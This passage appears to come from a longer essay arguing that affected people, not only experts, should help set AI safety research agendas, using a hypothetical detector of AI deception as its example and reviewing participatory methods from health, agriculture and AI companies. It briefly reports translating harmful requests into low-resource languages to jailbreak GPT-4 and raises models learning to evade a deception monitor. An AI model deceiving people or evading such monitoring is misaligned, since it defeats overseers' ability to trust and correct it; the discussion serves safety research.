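|---|---|---|
| The detector works on the models that matter | Speakers of rarely tested languages; people who handle fraud | Forms of deception missing from the training examples |
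| Developers adopt it | Engineers and compliance staff | What would make a team switch it off |
| It arrives in time | Officials who draft and enforce rules | How long a requirement takes to come into force |
| It changes a decision | People who already work with automated alarms | When staff stop paying attention |
| It does more good than harm | People affected by delays, false alarms or monitoring | Costs that no laboratory test records |

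Outsiders can widen the range of tests at the first link. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave harmful help with about 1 per cent of the requests in English, but with 79 per cent when an attacker could try several of these languages. Yong and colleagues used a public translation service, so experts could find this weakness once they thought to look, but a Zulu speaker would have been more likely to think of it first. The researchers know little about whether the detector's signal will survive in a much more capable model, and outsiders know less.

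The case for asking outsiders is clearest at the fourth link. Hospital software warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, and a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of the alerts. Some overrides were reasonable, because many alerts were irrelevant. A group that has only measured its detector's accuracy could easily assume that a correct warning will lead to action. A hospital pharmacist would ask how many warnings arrive each day, who has to respond to them, and what happens to that person if the release is late.

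The last row contains both kinds of question. A disabled customer can tell the researchers how a three-month delay would harm her, and they can add that fact to their estimate. But neither she nor the researchers can claim to be the expert on whether a small reduction in the chance of catastrophe justifies that harm.

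## Ways of involving the people affected, and their limits

A research group that wants to learn from people such as hospital pharmacists or disabled customers can draw on procedures developed by researchers in agriculture and health. AI companies have also tried several of their own since 2023. In health, getting answers from the public has often been easier than getting anyone to act on them.

### Drawing the theory together

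Agricultural researchers developed participatory impact pathways analysis (PIPA) so that project staff, other stakeholders and the people meant to benefit could write a theory of change together. They first used it in Ghana in January 2006, with seven projects on water and food. The participants meet for a workshop with these steps:

1. They draw a problem tree, which traces the problem back through its causes until it reaches something the project can work on. This shows what the project must produce for other people to use.
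2. They imagine that the project ended successfully two years ago, and describe who is now using its results and how.
3. They map the people and organisations that already work on the problem, and the connections between them.
4. They draw a second map with the connections that success would require, and compare the two.
5. They combine the chain of causes and the maps into a timeline.
6. If they wish, they choose measurable targets and dates for revisiting the theory.

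The two maps are the main addition to the procedure that Anderson taught to neighbourhood groups. The first map for the deception detector might show many connections to other researchers and one to a developer's safety team. The second would also need connections to the manager who approves releases and the engineers who respond to alarms at night. The group can use the missing connections to decide whom to approach next.

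The method does not guarantee that beneficiaries take part. When several projects share a workshop, the basic requirement is two people from each, preferably including the project leader, so a workshop on irrigation could go ahead without any farmers. Published accounts mostly explain how to run the workshops, and there is little evidence on whether the resulting theories are better than those staff would write alone.

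### Ranking the unanswered questions

The James Lind Alliance's partnerships have a narrower aim. They rank research questions and leave the theory of change to others. The Alliance has supported more than 200 of them, according to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*. The procedure has eight steps, which Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, set out:

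1. Form a steering group of patients, carers and clinicians, with an adviser from the Alliance.
2. Run a survey to collect questions that people think research has not answered.
3. Sort the replies into a list of 40 to 70 questions.
4. Cut the list to between 20 and 30 with a second survey, and check that research has not already answered them.
5. Hold a workshop to agree on a Top 10.
6. Publish the Top 10 and the shortlist.
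7. Work with funders and researchers to influence their decisions.
8. Follow what happens to the priorities.

The Alliance added the last two steps recently, and they are less well developed than the others.

#### Did anyone fund the answers?

In 2020 Staley and colleagues knew of no audit of how many Top 10 questions had received funding. They interviewed 20 people who between them knew 25 partnerships, and found that the partnerships' results varied widely. The partnership on mild to moderate hearing loss identified nine funded projects that addressed its priorities. The one on Lyme disease, whose treatment doctors dispute, could not persuade any clinical researcher to join its steering group, and seven years later no British study had addressed its priorities. The leader of the partnerships on eczema and cellulitis, a skin infection, thought the eczema partnership had an advantage because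 an eczema charity supported it, while no charity existed for cellulitis.

Even a high rate of funding would not show that patients had changed the research. If funders paid for seven of a partnership's ten questions but would have paid for five of them anyway, the partnership accounts for only two of the seven. Researchers tended to cite a Top 10 question to strengthen the case for a study they already planned. The interviewers heard of no researcher who had changed plans to take up a priority, or dropped a subject because it was not on a list.

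Priorities can also change meaning when they are turned into studies, so patients need to stay involved after the ranking. One partnership on young people's mental health asked how parenting styles affect the results of treatment, and funders took this to be about parents who have a mental illness themselves. In another case, Britain's National Institute for Health Research responded to a priority about continence in disabled children by requesting a survey of what the health service does. Parents pointed out that this would miss what families do for themselves. They added it to a successful application, and two of them became co-investigators.

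Doctors in children's emergency medicine had more success with a list of research priorities they wrote alone. In 2015 a British and Irish research network collected 60 questions from its members and chose its priorities without patients or families. The network has since addressed most of those priorities, and its studies have helped to change national guidelines. The list probably succeeded because the people who wrote it also ran the studies. This suggests that a consultation works better when somebody with the power to act has agreed in advance to use the results, though it does not show that the doctors chose the right questions.

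### Public input on AI

#### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to test what would happen if the public wrote the list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

Researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, and asked them for rules that a chatbot should follow. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements, and had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates and anything they considered nonsensical, hateful or irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

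Software sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

A statement needed a score of at least 0.723 to be kept, which meant about 85 per cent agreement in each group if both agreed equally. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 50 per cent of the smaller one supported a statement, it would have the support of roughly four-fifths of all voters, but it would score only 0.475 (0.95 × 0.50) and fail.

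*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula only partly addresses this objection, because it lets a sizeable minority block a principle but does not help people too few to form a group of their own. A request also fails if it matters a great deal to 2 per cent of people and everyone else passes over it.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched Anthropic's own, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The one trained on the public's constitution was less biased in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes, including disability, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution,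 so they can't be certain that the improvement came from the model following the public's principles. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from this research to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

Participants could influence only how a chatbot behaves. The researchers removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. That made sense for training a chatbot, but the public might reasonably expect a say in whether an AI system should inform on its users.

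#### OpenAI's grants and survey

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that applicants chose from a list of policy questions and that the grants covered only model behaviour, although OpenAI acknowledged that democratic oversight could also benefit other subjects, such as AI's economic impact.

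OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes what ten winning teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, learned. One team, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines on subjects including vaccine information that won more than 72 per cent support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. But in each of its sessions, a few people thought it wrong to stop an AI assistant answering certain questions, whatever the reason. Several teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day. People recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, and most teams had serious difficulty reaching people with poor internet access.

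OpenAI then set up a team to put public input into practice. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who each ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, and people agreed with this ranking about 80 per cent of the time. This figure may overstate support for the rules themselves, because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data.

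OpenAI adopted some of the changes drawn from the survey, postponed others and rejected the rest. It said it was less likely to change rules near the top of its hierarchy, which have the most authority, so the public had the least influence over them. It also did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

#### Deliberations in 2025 and 2026

The most recent exercises have given people more time and information. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum on AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. The forum brought together 503 people from the United States and India, with support from six companies, including Meta and Microsoft. Participants read briefing materials that outside organisations had checked for balance, questioned experts and talked in small groups. They preferred to use agents for low-risk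 tasks, but were open to medical and financial uses if, for example, the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. The companies praised the forum, but the announcement names no product or policy they changed.

A month earlier, the same laboratory had asked 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado to consider the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which covers algorithms that make decisions about people. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compares their views with those of control groups, which helps separate the effect of deliberation from other changes in opinion. In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 citizens met in November 2025 and wrote 20 proposals. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents these proposals with a survey of 734 residents.

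| Exercise | What participants could influence | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution | Principles for a chatbot | A research model, and later one principle for Claude |
| OpenAI's grants | Methods for setting rules for models | A new team at OpenAI |
| OpenAI's survey | Rules for models | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Stanford's forum on agents | Advice to six companies | No specific change announced |
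| Stanford's deliberation on Colorado's law | Advice on regulation | Evidence for lawmakers, with no binding force |
| The Swiss assembly | Proposals of the citizens' own | 20 published proposals |

None of the company exercises let participants decide which safety problems researchers should study. The Swiss citizens had more freedom in what they proposed, but their organisers do not control a leading AI company.

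### An agenda by experts

Experts have also produced shared research agendas without such panels. Eight experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, drafted *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), drawing on existing lists of priorities from bodies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the draft at a conference in April 2025 and sent in comments. The final version sorts technical research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

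More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The process brought together American and Chinese researchers, competing companies and government institutes, which a panel of patients or citizens could not easily have done. Civil society groups took part too, but most contributors study, build or regulate AI for a living. The process also started from the field's existing lists, so it could easily repeat any gap they all share.

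The 2026 edition gives new prominence to sexual deepfakes and to chatbots that encourage vulnerable users' harmful beliefs, both of which had already caused serious harm. Teachers or mental health nurses might have raised these dangers sooner, although nobody has tested this. The edition also notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Yet its scope excludes AI policy research, which might solve this adoption problem.

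A broad consensus can also hide disagreement about theories of change, because people can agree that a line of research raises important technical questions but disagree about whether it will reduce risk. Casper, one of the 2026 edition's lead writers, wants to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals.

### Objections to participation

#### Lay people cannot judge the technical links

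This is largely true, and a week of briefings would not change it. Some of the people Staley and colleagues interviewed had a similar worry about medicine, that patients may never think of a basic science question that later proves crucial. None of the charities in their study had decided to fund only the partnerships' priorities.

Participants in Stanford's forum said what safeguard they would want before an AI agent handled their money, and engineers can treat that as a design requirement. They did not have to judge how reliable agents are, and asking them to estimate the error rate would have made the consultation a poor one.

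#### Consultation is too slow

A James Lind Alliance partnership usually takes a year or more, while some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. Xiyue (2026) concedes in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that an assembly can't diagnose a technical failure or choose a response during an emergency. It could instead set limits on emergency action beforehand and judge afterwards whether officials kept to them.

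Smaller consultations also take little time. A three-month panel would use 5 per cent of a five-year project's schedule, and the detector group could continue its technical work meanwhile. It is harder to deal with the fact that opinions change, as OpenAI's grantees found. People may no longer support a limit they chose two years before an emergency, so the group would need to ask again from time to time.

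#### Some information is dangerous to share

Someone who knew exactly which lies the detector misses could train a model to tell them. Participants rarely need that detail. They can decide how many missed deceptions they would accept in exchange for fewer false alarms if they are given the error rates and a description of the consequences.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the field long kept its distance from the public, partly for fear of setting off a race to build superintelligence. The fear had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on the subject helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI. But the article argues that the field's silence left room for industry lobbyists and populist politicians. Now that the race is public, silence offers much less protection than it might have in 2013.

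A developer can also claim secrecy for its own convenience, so a separate body, such as a government institute, should decide what to withhold from a panel.

#### Participants may not represent those affected

The samples in these exercises have gaps. Huang and colleagues excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, and their survey company could not balance the sample by race. OpenAI's participants had to read English. People in either excluded group may still be affected by AI, for instance when a hospital or employer uses it.

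Even with better random sampling, a panel can miss the people a safety measure harms. If a measure seriously harms one person in 100, a random panel of 40 has a 67 per cent chance of including none of them. A random sample suits questions about what the public as a whole will accept, but a group that wants to know how a measure affects blind users should deliberately recruit several. Those recruits cannot replace the random sample, because people whom a measure harms may not weigh its benefits to everyone else fairly.

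#### Nobody can ask future people

Future people would bear much of the harm of a catastrophe, and no sampling method can reach them. Some governments have tried having living people speak for them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some groups of residents to discuss its plans as if they were living in 2060. Those groups tended to give more weight to difficult long-term problems than groups that spoke for the present.

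The residents of Yahaba could only guess what people in 2060 will want, but experts who plan for future people are guessing too, so the difficulty is no reason to prefer experts. It gives both groups a reason to avoid choices that later generations could not reverse, such as allowing a catastrophe or, possibly, locking in a surveillance system meant to prevent one.

### Consultation for show

Other critics think participation often gives people too little power. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing", in which a company uses a brief consultation to make its product look fair. They point out that people already take part in AI by supplying labour, often without knowing it, for example when they label photographs to pass a website's security check. Consultation can be just as one-sided if the company chooses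 the questions, collects the answers and then ends the relationship.

In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues make a related argument and give an example of stronger participation. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked its community to record speech so that it could build language technology. About 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours in ten days. Te Hiku kept control of the recordings and refused to hand them to outside companies, so its community could decide whether and how anyone used its language. Participants in Stanford's forum had no way to make the six companies act on their views.

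Even people who are promised influence may not get it. In 2019 France convened 150 randomly chosen citizens to propose climate policies, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without a filter". He later rejected some, and his government weakened others. When the citizens met again in 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work.

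A research group can guard against token consultation by stating in advance which decision is still open, who will make it and by when. Afterwards it can publish a response to every proposal, explain why it rejected any of them, and ask the participants whether it understood them correctly. If nothing the public says could change the group's plans, it should not hold the consultation.

### Dividing the questions for one agenda

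For the deception detector, the division could look like this:

| Who should answer | Questions |
|---|---|
| Technical experts | Does the signal persist in new models? How often does the detector miss deception or raise a false alarm? Can a model learn to evade it? |
| Affected people | Which harms count? How much of each is tolerable, and in exchange for what? Who may use the detector on whom, and who may see the results? |
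| Both | Which kinds of deception should the tests include? How sensitive should the detector be? When should a warning delay a release? |

It is easy to forget to ask who may use the detector on whom, because it examines a model and not a person. But a model sometimes writes something false because its user asked it to. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant for a cover story so that she can leave a violent partner, and the detector flags the text and saves it in a log. If her partner manages the family's account and can read the log, the detector has exposed her. People who work in a women's refuge would probably think of this risk much sooner than the researchers would.

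Choosing the detector's sensitivity requires both groups because it combines a measurement with a value judgement. In an invented example, a model gives 100,000 answers a day, of which ten are deceptive. On a low setting, the detector catches six of the ten and wrongly flags 100 honest answers. On a high setting, it catches nine and wrongly flags 2,000. The high setting catches three more deceptions but raises 1,900 more false alarms, so it is worth choosing only if a missed deception is more than about 633 times as bad as a false alarm. People might accept many more false alarms per extra deception caught for a system that runs a power station than for one that recommends films.

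A local panel of affected people cannot settle every question about tolerable risk. Customers and hospital staff can judge what delays and false alarms are tolerable, because they will bear them. But a global catastrophe would affect almost everyone, and 40 people recruited by a research group cannot accept that risk for everyone else. For this risk, the group should use limits set by governments or international bodies where they exist, and say openly that it is making its own judgement where they do not.

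The group should ask these questions before it builds the detector. If refuge workers and patients object to logging users' conversations, the researchers will need a detector that works without storing them. They might then have to find out whether a model's developer can investigate a warning from the pattern of internal activity alone. The workers and patients would have prompted this new research question even though they could not have judged whether the detector works.
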